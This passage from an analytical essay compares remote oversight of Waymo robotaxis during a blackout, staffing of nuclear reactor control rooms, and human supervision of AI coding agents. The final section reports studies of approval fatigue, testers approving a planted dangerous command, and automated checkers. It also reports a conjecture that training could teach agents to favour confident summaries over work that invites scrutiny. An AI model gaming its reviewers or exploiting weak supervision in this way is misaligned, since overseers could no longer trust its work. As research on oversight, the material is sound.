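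| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to its depot because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city and monitoring the situation |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to confirm a crossing rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive that a car is blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire |
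| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up its efforts to park or recall the cars |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive replies that all the locations are clear |
| Next day | Service resumes except where the power is still out |

Waymo has not explained why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set at about that time, which may have made the intersections harder to judge, and the streets were already congested.

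Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People retrieved the car by hand in the remaining cases, at most 63, and some of those cars had already parked out of the way.

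Waymo cautioned that congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour, not dark signals, caused some of these stops. The company would have to review each one to know whether the car had needed help. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

But the 96 per cent figure doesn't show how long the cars blocked the road. A car that stood in an intersection for 40 minutes and then drove on counts the same as one that left after two minutes. The commission had asked how long the stoppages lasted, but Waymo gave no durations. Even if every stop lasted only the two-minute minimum, the cars stood still for 53 hours in total.

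### Why a workable ratio failed

A ratio of cars to staff is based on average demand, which is a good guide only if cars need help independently of one another. Suppose each of 3,000 cars requests help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The fleet sends 50 requests a minute and keeps 25 agents busy on average. That number would usually vary by chance between about 15 and 35, so 70 agents would almost never all be busy. The 829 cars in San Francisco would account for only about seven of those 25 busy agents.

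A blackout is a common cause that makes all the cars in the area ask more often at once. Each answer may also take longer, because the agent has to judge a crowded intersection without working signals. The number of busy agents is:

Agents busy = number of cars × questions per car per minute × minutes per answer

| Each of 829 cars asks once in | Agents busy at 30 seconds an answer | At 60 seconds | At 90 seconds |
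|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| 20 minutes | 21 | 41 | 62 |
| 10 minutes | 41 | 83 | 124 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 166 | 249 |

If all 829 cars asked for help once in ten minutes, they would send about 83 questions a minute. Answers averaging 30 seconds would occupy 41 of the roughly 70 agents on duty for the whole fleet, while 90-second answers would require 124. The team would run out of agents once the average answer took more than about 51 seconds, or sooner if cars in other cities also needed help.

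Cars then have to wait. If each answer takes 90 seconds, 70 agents can serve about 47 cars a minute. If each car drives for ten minutes between questions and sends no new ones while it waits, the queue stops growing when about 360 of the 829 cars are stopped, each for nearly eight minutes. The queue could keep growing if stopped cars blocked others and caused more requests, much as timeouts added to the backlog at AWS.

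These assumed rates are probably too pessimistic. They imply well over 2,000 stops of more than two minutes in the 55 minutes before Waymo suspended rides, but Waymo recorded 1,593 in 11 hours. The 829 cars were probably not all in the area at once, and Waymo published the figure of 70 agents two months later, so a different number may have been on duty that afternoon.

Hiring staff in proportion to the fleet would not remove the problem. When cars send requests independently, random peaks and lulls partly cancel out, so a larger fleet needs proportionally fewer spare staff. In a blackout, many cars send requests at once, so doubling the fleet doubles the number of requests.

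*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) gives a method for calculating how many staff a remote support centre needs when requests arrive in large batches. Each batch comes from a single uncertain car, whose software simulates many possible situations and asks different people about them. The authors found remote support much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. The method also allows requests from different cars to be correlated, but to plan for a blackout, a company would still have to estimate how many cars it would affect.

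Waymo had prepared for a different common cause, the loss of a support centre. If one of its four centres fails, the others take over its work. This helps little when a surge of requests exceeds the capacity of all four.

### Noticing the event and answering the cars

Waymo was slow to recognise that hundreds of separate requests were part of one event that its staff could not handle, and individual cars waited too long for answers.

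The company knew about the blackout by about 3 p.m., when it began recalling cars because of power failures at its own facilities. It seems to have realised only later that dark signals could overwhelm its agents. It suspended rides 55 minutes after the surge at about 5 p.m. The shared pool may have made the pattern hard to see, since each agent dealt with one car briefly and then moved on to another. An agent who answered three questions in a row about dark signals would have had reason to suspect a wider problem, but only someone looking at the total number of requests could tell how large it was.

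Cars normally get an answer within seconds, but during the blackout there were too few people to answer every car. The longer wait probably had little to do with skill, because confirming that a car may cross a dark intersection is a familiar task, unlike the diagnosis that the Enbridge control room failed to make.

The two delays need different remedies. Extra agents would have answered requests faster but would not have alerted managers to stop sending cars into the area. Suspending rides promptly would have kept new cars out of the queue, but the cars already in the area still had to cross dark intersections to reach a depot, which could lead to more requests. Telling them to park nearby would avoid some of those crossings, if they could find space in the congestion.

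### Fewer questions and more responsibility for the car

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had introduced an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should help it notice an event sooner. The company can also now mark an area as having a blackout. Cars there then receive the reason the signals are dark and send fewer requests. In the illustration above, if marking the area cut each car's requests from one every 10 minutes to one every 30, the 829 cars would occupy 41 agents even if each answer took 90 seconds. Without that reduction, Waymo would need at least 54 more agents on duty, who would have little to do on most days.

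When a car asks for confirmation less often, a person is less likely to catch its mistakes. For example, if confirmation prevented one unsafe crossing in every 5,000, dropping it would have led to one or two more unsafe crossings among the 7,000 that day. That could be a reasonable tradeoff for clearing the streets, but Waymo has not published the error rates needed to judge.

Remote agents also make mistakes. According to Senator Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The car did not reject the agent's advice, although the companies say their cars will reject unsafe advice.

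A car can also misjudge a blackout if it treats every dark signal as a four-way stop, because police may be directing traffic by hand, as they did in San Francisco. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its fleet in November 2026 to update how the cars handle such intersections. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the recall on the car website AutoSpies, describes a crash on 8 May. A car had stopped for an officer, but passing traffic briefly hid the officer from view, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. The summary doesn't link the crash to the blackout changes, but the crash is an example of a situation that a car must handle correctly when it doesn't ask for help.

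### The city's account

City officials described a more serious disruption at a hearing on 2 March 2026. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, said problems with the cars had begun "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco, whereas Waymo had described several hours without notable trouble. Carroll linked the problems to the moment the city "went dark", which could mean either the power failure or nightfall. Waymo could resolve the disagreement by publishing the number of stops in each hour.

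Emergency dispatchers also had to wait. They called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The blackout apparently overloaded this line as well as the service that handles the cars' requests for help, so the city lost its usual way of getting a blocked street cleared.

Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had disengaged and moved themselves. Futurism reported that Carroll counted at least four intersections where police had to help. She included cases in which officers called the company or a tow truck, so both counts could be right. In its own filing with the commission, San Francisco listed three events in which robotaxis directly affected the fire department's response, but warned that city records could not give a complete picture.

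The magazine Fast Company later examined hundreds of pages of government records. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of that investigation, one robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to the substation fire lost several minutes moving a stuck car. The dispatchers' 31 calls took a total of nearly three hours. If that includes the 53 minutes on hold, the other calls averaged about four minutes, so the longest wait was not typical. But emergency calls had risen by 40 per cent, and dispatchers had little time to spare.

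Carroll told the hearing that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo replied that first responders had asked to be able to move its cars, and that it wanted to limit how often they had to. It has also trained first responders to work with its vehicles. Training makes each rescue quicker, but the city still supplies the extra staff when the company can't handle a surge.

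### What critics proposed

Missy Cummings, whose fan-out research also concerned waiting vehicles, called for federal regulation of remote operations and wants companies to have backup staff for a catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Both said companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail.

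Backup staff would help in a blackout like this one if they practise often enough to answer well. They would help much less in an earthquake, which could cut communications between cars and agents or leave no safe route for an agent to suggest. Koopman's test is more demanding because it also covers what the car does when no help is available.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith argued that a car may not deserve the label "level 4" if it simply pauses in a lane of traffic while waiting for help, in a way a human driver would not. Engineers use that label for vehicles that can reach a reasonably safe state without a person taking over. Smith wants the industry's definition to set a minimum standard for that state.

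Waymo says a car that loses its connection to the agents can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. On 20 December, some cars apparently had a working connection but got no answer, and they stayed where they were. With a time limit on waiting, a car could respond to a long queue as it does to a lost connection, by looking for a place to pull over. This might keep some cars from adding to a jam, though it wouldn't clear an intersection that is already jammed.

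Smith also suspected that companies manage excess requests badly. In some images of the blackout, robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. If five cars are stuck in a line, answering the last one first doesn't help, because it can't move until those ahead have gone. A system that handles each request separately may therefore waste agents' limited time, while one that considers the whole street could answer the front car first. Smith wrote some of this before Waymo explained the backlog, and he presented it as speculation. Waymo has since confirmed the overload but has not described how it ordered the queue.

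Tesla used the blackout to argue that its remote staff, who all work in the United States, are more reliable than Waymo's partly overseas team (Thubron, *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*). The published evidence suggests a shortage of agents, which moving them to another country would not fix. Tesla's service also used human drivers in some of its cars, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a driverless Tesla fleet would have coped.

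### Later stoppages

Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco streets again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people tried to leave the waterfront after the fireworks. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reports that some people were stuck behind the cars for over three hours. Dozens of robotaxis got caught in the traffic near the Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. More remote agents would have done little to help cars that had no room to move or no charge left. Keeping cars away from the crowd would have helped more, and Waymo could have planned for that because the fireworks had a published date, unlike a substation fire.

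Flooding is another common cause. Waymo paused its service in five southern cities in May 2026 and recalled nearly 4,000 cars after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* and Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). On 18 November heavy rain reached the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo suspended rides at about 11 a.m. By then at least two cars had blocked traffic on flooded streets.

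Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before suspending service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. That is an improvement on its response to the blackout, when it waited until the cars were already in difficulty. But forecasters had predicted the rain, so the episode is a weak test of whether Waymo would now recognise an unexpected event sooner.

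### Rules on remote staff in late 2026

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for robotaxis, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. After the blackout, the DMV said it was drafting rules to ensure that remote drivers "meet high standards for safety, accountability and responsiveness". Waymo says its agents do not drive, so whether the rules would cover them depends partly on how the DMV defines a remote driver.

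Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law, addresses some of the city's complaints. From July 2026, it requires companies to staff an emergency telephone line for first responders and to direct their cars away from an area when emergency officials send an electronic instruction. Such an instruction could have cleared cars from the blackout area earlier if officials had sent it before the streets jammed.

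In January 2026, the commission also asked whether it should set a maximum time for passengers to reach customer support. Waymo opposed both a limit and a requirement to report waiting times, because staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars improve. It also argued that the blackout raised no safety issue for the commission's current rule-making. A few hours of long waits hardly change a yearly average, so the commission would need waiting times for the worst hour to see how a surge affected passengers.

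The state's strongest power is over permits. On 17 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars had driven into closed lanes and construction zones. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls two days later, one for closed lanes and one for intersections where people direct the traffic. The ban and the recalls address how the cars drive, and Waymo still decides how many remote staff to have.

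U.S. Senator Edward J. Markey's investigation found in spring 2026 that no standards governed remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that companies were deciding for themselves how much network delay was safe. Markey said in a statement from his office that he would introduce a bill with rules on where agents work, their qualifications, network delay and reporting. The statement did not mention spare capacity for emergencies.

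A limit on network delay would not have prevented the blackout stoppages. Signals between Waymo's cars and its overseas agents typically take a quarter of a second each way, while the commission counts only stops of at least two minutes. A rule aimed at queues would limit how long a car may wait in a traffic lane for an answer and require the company to show that it can meet that limit when every car in a city requests help at once.

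## Reactor control rooms: few operators for many units

Unlike robotaxi companies, US nuclear plants must meet federal rules on the minimum number of operators and their training. Several of these rules followed the accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979, when the crew took more than two hours to realise that a valve had stuck open.

### The stuck valve at Three Mile Island

Just after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The steam generators remove heat from the reactor's cooling water, so the cooling water grew hotter and expanded. A relief valve above the pressuriser opened to lower the pressure, and the reactor shut itself down eight seconds into the accident. The valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its cooling water.

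A light on the control panel came on when current flowed to the valve's controls and went off when the current stopped. It showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. When it went off, the operators assumed that the valve had closed.

No instrument measured the water level in the core, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser. That level was rising, at first because pumps were adding water and later because steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the pressuriser. The operators had been trained not to let the system fill completely, because that makes its pressure hard to control. Less than five minutes into the accident, they shut off one emergency pump and cut the other back sharply. At one stage the reactor was gaining 50 gallons of water a minute and losing more than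 800, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*.

More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the crew explained away or missed several signs of a leak.

| Time | Sign of a leak | How the crew took it |
|---|---|---|
| First two hours | The pipe below the valve reached 285°F, and a procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve | They blamed heat left over from the valve's brief opening, in a pipe that usually ran hot because of a slight leak |
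| 4:11 a.m. | Water was collecting at the bottom of the reactor building | They did not know where it came from |
| 4:20 a.m. | Neutron counts rose because steam had displaced water in the core | They did not recognise the sign |
| About 5 a.m. | The main cooling pumps shook as steam passed through them | They feared for the pumps and had turned off all four by 5:41 |

The hot pipe resembles Enbridge's leak alarm. In both cases, staff had learned to discount a sign of a serious problem because a common and fairly harmless condition also produced it.

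The crew closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m., two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened. It is unclear who thought of closing it. A representative of the reactor's manufacturer had asked about the backup valve by phone shortly after 6 a.m. Frederick, one of the operators, credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but he also testified that the crew had run out of other ideas. Closing the valve stopped the leak, but the crew apparently still didn't understand how much water was missing, and nobody turned the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour. Much of the core stood above the water and overheated.

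### Procedures based on symptoms

Before the accident, each emergency procedure covered one kind of accident, so a crew had to decide which kind they faced before they knew what to do. Plants have since rewritten their procedures around symptoms such as falling pressure, rising temperature or loss of cooling, so a crew can now protect the reactor before finding the cause.

A simplified example applies this to Three Mile Island. At the plant's normal pressure of about 2,155 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 647°F. Water at 580°F is then 67 degrees below boiling. If the pressure falls to 1,300 pounds, water boils at just under 580°F and the margin is gone. A crew with a symptom-based procedure would:

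1. Confirm that the reactor has shut down.
2. Compare the water's temperature with the boiling point at the current pressure, and find no margin.
3. Run the emergency pumps at full flow until the margin returns, even if the pressuriser looks full.
4. Check that the steam generators are removing heat, and restore their water if they are dry.
5. Go through the places where water could escape and close the backup valve at each.

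The third step would have kept the core covered even if the crew had never found the stuck valve. Enbridge's ten-minute limit offered similar protection, but the staff did not follow it. A symptom-based procedure works only if the crew follows it even when they are confident they know better.

These procedures also depend on correct readings. Air France 447 shows how badly a crew can do when the displays mislead them. Dennis Bley, in *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*, lists other conditions that complicate real emergencies, including several failures at once, existing hidden faults, and events that resemble a familiar exercise. Bley was a member of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that reviews the NRC's safety work.

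His example is a 2010 fire at the H. B. Robinson nuclear plant. An electrical fault spread in a way that nobody could have diagnosed in the first seconds, and seven existing conditions affected what happened or how the operators saw it. The operators didn't notice that the reactor was cooling too fast. They said they had practised a similar-looking event on the simulator, one that often ended with the emergency pumps starting. Their familiarity with that event's symptoms had made the overcooling harder to see.

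Operators can bring a reactor to a safe state by following a symptom-based procedure, but someone still has to work out what failed before the plant can restart. The NRC required every plant to have a shift technical advisor on duty by January 1980 to help the shift supervisor diagnose abnormal events. The advisor needs an engineering degree or the equivalent. The NRC later let plants combine the post with that of a senior operator.

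### Three operators for twelve reactors

The American company NuScale Power designed a plant with up to twelve small reactors and a single control room. US rules covered at most two units per control room and required an operator at the controls of each fuelled unit, which would have meant up to twelve operators. NuScale first proposed six licensed operators and then three: two senior reactor operators, one of whom is in charge, and one reactor operator. The three-operator plan has no shift technical advisor, and one of the three may be elsewhere on the site.

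The NRC accepted the crew of three on 26 May 2021. Its evaluation appears in NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021). The decision gave future owners a technical basis for requesting an exemption from the usual staffing rules, but it did not license a plant.

NuScale began with a task analysis, which assigns each task to a crew member and lists the time available, the time needed and the effort involved. To justify dropping the technical advisor, the company reviewed the 27 tasks the advisor would have had. Seventeen were oversight tasks that the supervisor already shared. Eight were part of the emergency plan, for which the crew would get outside help, and the other two were administrative tasks that the crew could postpone.

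NuScale then tested the crew in a simulator of the twelve-module control room. Two crews of six had each completed three demanding scenarios in 2016, and two crews of three completed three new ones in 2019. In the first new scenario, a module suffered core damage whatever the crew did. The second combined a severe event on one module with trouble on another. The third affected all the modules at once, so the crew had to shut them down by hand. The scenarios also included failures of the automation.

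| What NuScale measured | What counted as success | Result with crews of three |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Completing the required tasks, within any time limit | The crews met every time limit, and one administrative task without a limit went unfinished in one run |
| Self-rated workload, from 0 to 100 | An acceptable level, judged together with interviews and observation | Averages from 10 to 28, with a peak of 80 |
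| Answers to questions about the plant's state | Adequate awareness during the hardest moments | Scores of 90 to 100 per cent, with an average of 97 |

A supervisor had the highest workload, during the scenario in which the crew could not succeed. NRC staff watched recordings of the runs and agreed that the crews had done well.

Six successful runs are still weak evidence about how often a crew would fail. Even if crews failed 39 per cent of the time, six successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The participants also knew that something would go wrong and had just had 30 hours of simulator practice, so the trials could not measure complacency after years of quiet shifts. All three operators were in the room from the start, although the plan allows one to be away. The NRC accepted this because two people could handle the few necessary actions.

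The stronger argument is that operators have a long time to act. A NuScale module can cool itself without pumps once it has shut down. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in a letter supporting the plan (*NuScale Topical Report*, 2021), notes that no accident in the standard safety analysis requires an operator to act within 72 hours. In rarer accidents, in which several safety systems fail, only two operator actions matter. One is adding water to the vessel around the reactor, for which the crew has about 90 minutes in the most demanding case.

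Suppose each of the twelve modules needed 20 minutes of one operator's time, like the emergency in the fan-out example. The operator would finish all twelve in four hours, well within the 72 hours, but could finish only four in 90 minutes. That would cause a problem only if several safety systems failed on five or more modules at once, and NuScale Power considers such a failure extremely improbable even on one module.

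Three operators can therefore run twelve units more because of passive cooling than because of the crew's skill. The NRC's conditions reflect this. An owner can use the staffing plan only if the safety analysis for standard accidents relies on no operator action, and if the two important actions are easy to recognise and one person can do them from the control room. The plant must also keep the display features used in the trials, such as alarms that link directly to the right procedure.

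Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has questioned the design's reliance on passive safety, according to Utility Dive. His objection also matters for staffing, because if passive cooling failed unexpectedly, a small crew would have to do the work that the design was supposed to spare them. The NRC replied that the design met its safety requirements, but it based that judgement on analysis and tests because no such plant had run.

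Lyman also pointed out that NuScale planned to sell a different design from the one under review. The trials simulated 50-megawatt modules, and the NRC has since approved a 77-megawatt version, as Power Magazine's *NuScale’s 77-MWe SMR Clears NRC Review, Sets Stage for First Firm Order* reports. More powerful modules produce more heat after shutdown, so an owner would have to show that the staffing conditions still hold. The control room for the new version was incomplete when NRC staff reviewed it.

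### An adviser outside the room

The NRC found that more automation helps keep the work manageable with twelve units but may create new kinds of error. The advisory committee worried that operators would become over-confident in the computerised displays. It wanted crews to practise handling both partial, confusing display failures and a complete loss of the displays. It also recommended adding an independent engineer to the crew until a plant had gained experience with several modules.

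Bley agreed to drop the technical advisor for NuScale but warned against treating the decision as a precedent. NuScale's operators learn to shut down a module that confuses them, leave it to cool and turn to the others, which removes a major distraction. A second senior operator can supply the advisor's knowledge and share the work. But that person is busy running the plant, and Bley thought only someone not running the plant could reliably question the crew's shared view.

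He cited an experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway. The researchers placed the advisor at the supervisor's desk, at the next desk, or in a separate room with displays. They observed groupthink, in which members of a group stop questioning what they all believe, in the first two arrangements but not when the advisor sat in the separate room. The crews preferred to have the advisor with them, but supervisors then tended to use the advisor as an extra operator.

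NRC staff gave this result little weight because groupthink had done no harm in the experiment. Bley replied that this was luck. His argument fits Three Mile Island, where someone outside the control room asked about the backup valve by telephone. It also suggests a useful form of remote supervision, in which a distant expert sees the same data as the crew but cannot operate the controls.

The experiment varied the advisor's position, not the number of units, so it cannot confirm that three people can manage twelve reactors. The independent experiments on drones and ships varied or estimated the number of vehicles, but a ship 20 seconds from a collision is a poor model for a reactor whose operators can wait three days before acting. Most of the direct evidence for that ratio comes from NuScale's own trials.

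### Licences, simulators and their cost

Operators of US power reactors must be licensed. Candidates study physics, heat transfer, the plant's systems, its emergency procedures and ways of limiting core damage. They then take an NRC examination that includes a test in a simulator of the plant. Licensed operators repeat their training in cycles of at most two years. They take a test of their operating skills every year and a written examination in each cycle.

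The plant has to base the training on an analysis of the job, test whether trainees have learned it, and revise it based on their later performance. Bley credits the industry with replacing stylised exercises with realistic ones in which several things fail. Realistic exercises should help crews more than repeating the same few accidents, although the Robinson fire shows that practice can also mislead. Experiments on refresher training support regular practice of rare procedures but do not establish how well that practice transfers to new faults.

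Training on this scale is expensive mainly because it takes operators away from their ordinary work. Suppose each operator works 1,800 hours a year and spends 300 of them in training. Keeping three people on duty around the clock takes 26,280 hours a year, which requires about 14.6 employees without training and 17.5 with it. The employer needs a fifth more operators and must also pay for instructors and a simulator.

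| Employer | Assumed training per person each year | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor plant | 300 hours | 17% |
| Pipeline control room with two 12-hour emergency exercises | 24 hours | 1.3% |

A pipeline company like Enbridge could therefore increase its emergency practice several times over and still spend far less time on it than this reactor plant. If a robotaxi company with 70 remote agents on duty gave the same share of staff time to training as the reactor plant, it would need enough employees to fill 84 positions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a badly handled failure can do. NuScale's plan lowers the training cost per reactor because three extra employees serve up to twelve modules.

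### Remote operation of very small reactors

Microreactors are smaller still. Companies intend to build them in factories and deploy them in fleets, according to Orrick's *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026). Radiant is developing a one-megawatt reactor. If it needed the 17.5 operators calculated above, at $100,000 each, their pay alone would add about 20 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour, even if the reactor ran all year. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to use fewer operators, or to have operators supervise several reactors remotely.

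The NRC has moved towards allowing this with Part 53, its new licensing rule for advanced reactors, which took effect on 29 April 2026. According to the American Nuclear Society, the rule permits smaller operating staffs and "generally licensed" operators. The rule itself authorises these operators if they meet its conditions, so they do not each apply to the NRC. PolicyRisk's summary of the rule, *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, adds that Part 53 contemplates remote operation. The smaller staffs and lighter licensing are meant for reactors that can limit an accident without human help.

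In April 2026 the NRC also proposed Part 57, a separate rule for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. NRC chairman Ho Nieh described its aims as "safety, scale, and speed" in Nuclear News' *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework* (2026). A reactor would qualify only if it held at most 10 metric tons of nuclear fuel and an accident would expose someone at the edge of the site to no more than 1 rem of radiation, less than an average American receives in two years. The NRC asked for comments by 15 June on remote and autonomous operation, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026).

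These limits partly answer the objection that a distant operator might misread an emergency, because a slow diagnosis does little harm if the reactor shuts down and cools by itself. This answer depends on the quality of the analysis behind it, and outside experts may have less chance to check that analysis in future. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that the NRC narrowed the role of its advisory committee in November 2026.

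Remote operators also cannot inspect the plant in person. At Three Mile Island, a technician walked through a neighbouring building with a portable detector and found rising radiation. A remote operator would have to rely on fixed instruments or send someone, which could take hours at an isolated site. Identical reactors may also share a fault. If the fault shut down twenty of them on the same day, each might be safe, but twenty customers would lose power and press for a restart.

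After a reactor shuts down, passive cooling protects it while operators work out what happened. It gives less protection if they settle on the wrong explanation and restart the reactor. Enbridge's staff made that mistake with a pipeline twice in one night, although the company's procedure required someone to inspect the line first. The NRC could require an on-site inspection before a remote operator restarts a reactor after an unexplained shutdown.

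## One person supervising many AI agents

Programmers now supervise automated processes too, often several AI agents at once. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent asked to fix a program can read the files, change them, run the tests and try again without further instructions.

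The supervisor can approve actions before the agent takes them, step in while it works, or review the finished result. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from programming, which accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its customers. Much of the evidence also comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and benefits if customers feel safe giving it more freedom.

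### How many agents one person runs

Few sources count how many agents each person supervises, and the best available figures measure how much work agents do for each person. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four instructions, so one person had to follow roughly 40 actions and nearly 10,000 words of output.

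*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. By then the company attributed about 90 per cent of its code changes to AI.

How many agents a person can supervise depends heavily on how long each one works alone. The median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. By the fan-out formula, a person could handle two agents that each work for 45 seconds and then need 45 seconds of attention, or ten agents that each work for 45 minutes and then need five minutes of attention.

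### Approving actions

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between one instruction and its next stop.)

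Anthropic concluded that experienced users had switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the data more sceptically, noting that these users gave the agent more freedom but didn't intervene much more often. The rise in interruptions is ambiguous because someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting. Interruptions would therefore increase after a switch to automatic approval even if the person paid no more attention. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only about a third of all interruptions. Another 17 per cent came from people who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

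Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. If everyone who read the command would have refused it, testers were reading about one request in seven overall, and about one in twenty after 50 or more requests.

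Real users' 97 per cent approval rate proves little by itself, because a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9 per cent of requests if 999 commands in 1,000 were safe. The planted command is better evidence because the researchers knew the right answer. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than they would be at work. The decline during a session may also be partly misleading. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the command at random, and testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth.

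An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent), including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused only six that the checker let through, so human approval added almost nothing for commands of this kind. Anthropic made the checker the default for most individual and team customers in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Bainbridge's argument applies to those reviews, because supervisors who no longer see routine requests get less practice in judging the difficult ones.

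People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. Many of the rejections may have been about preferences rather than safety, but reviewing one plan is probably a better use of a supervisor's attention than approving forty individual steps.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* extends Bainbridge's argument to agents in general, claiming that people who seldom intervene get worse at intervening. It also argues that repeated requests for approval cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper adds that developers may train later agents on these approvals. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour confident summaries over work that invites scrutiny. The testers refused less often over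 time, which fits the claim about fatigue, but the effect on training is so far a conjecture.

### Reviewing finished work

Software companies usually have a colleague check each code change before it becomes part of the product. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level by April 2026, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The table combines this growth with the study's figures on review, so its numbers are approximate.

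| Human review of each change | Per 100 changes before | In the same length of time by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers apparently had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and the extra work mostly got a quick approval or no human review. AI review filled much of the gap, rising from about 19 to 84 per cent of changes.

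Quality did not obviously fall as human review declined. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have been effective, or the earlier human comments may have caught few serious faults. Faults may also have taken longer to surface than the 14 days covered by the check for bug fixes. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out slower damage. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable place to adopt AI.

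Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 code changes a quarter in open-source AI research projects. For people who ran fleets of agents, the share of changes reviewed by a colleague fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, when the researchers could detect no AI-written changes, to below 30 per cent. The measure counts only formal reviews by other people, so it excludes any checking the fleet's supervisor did before submitting the work.

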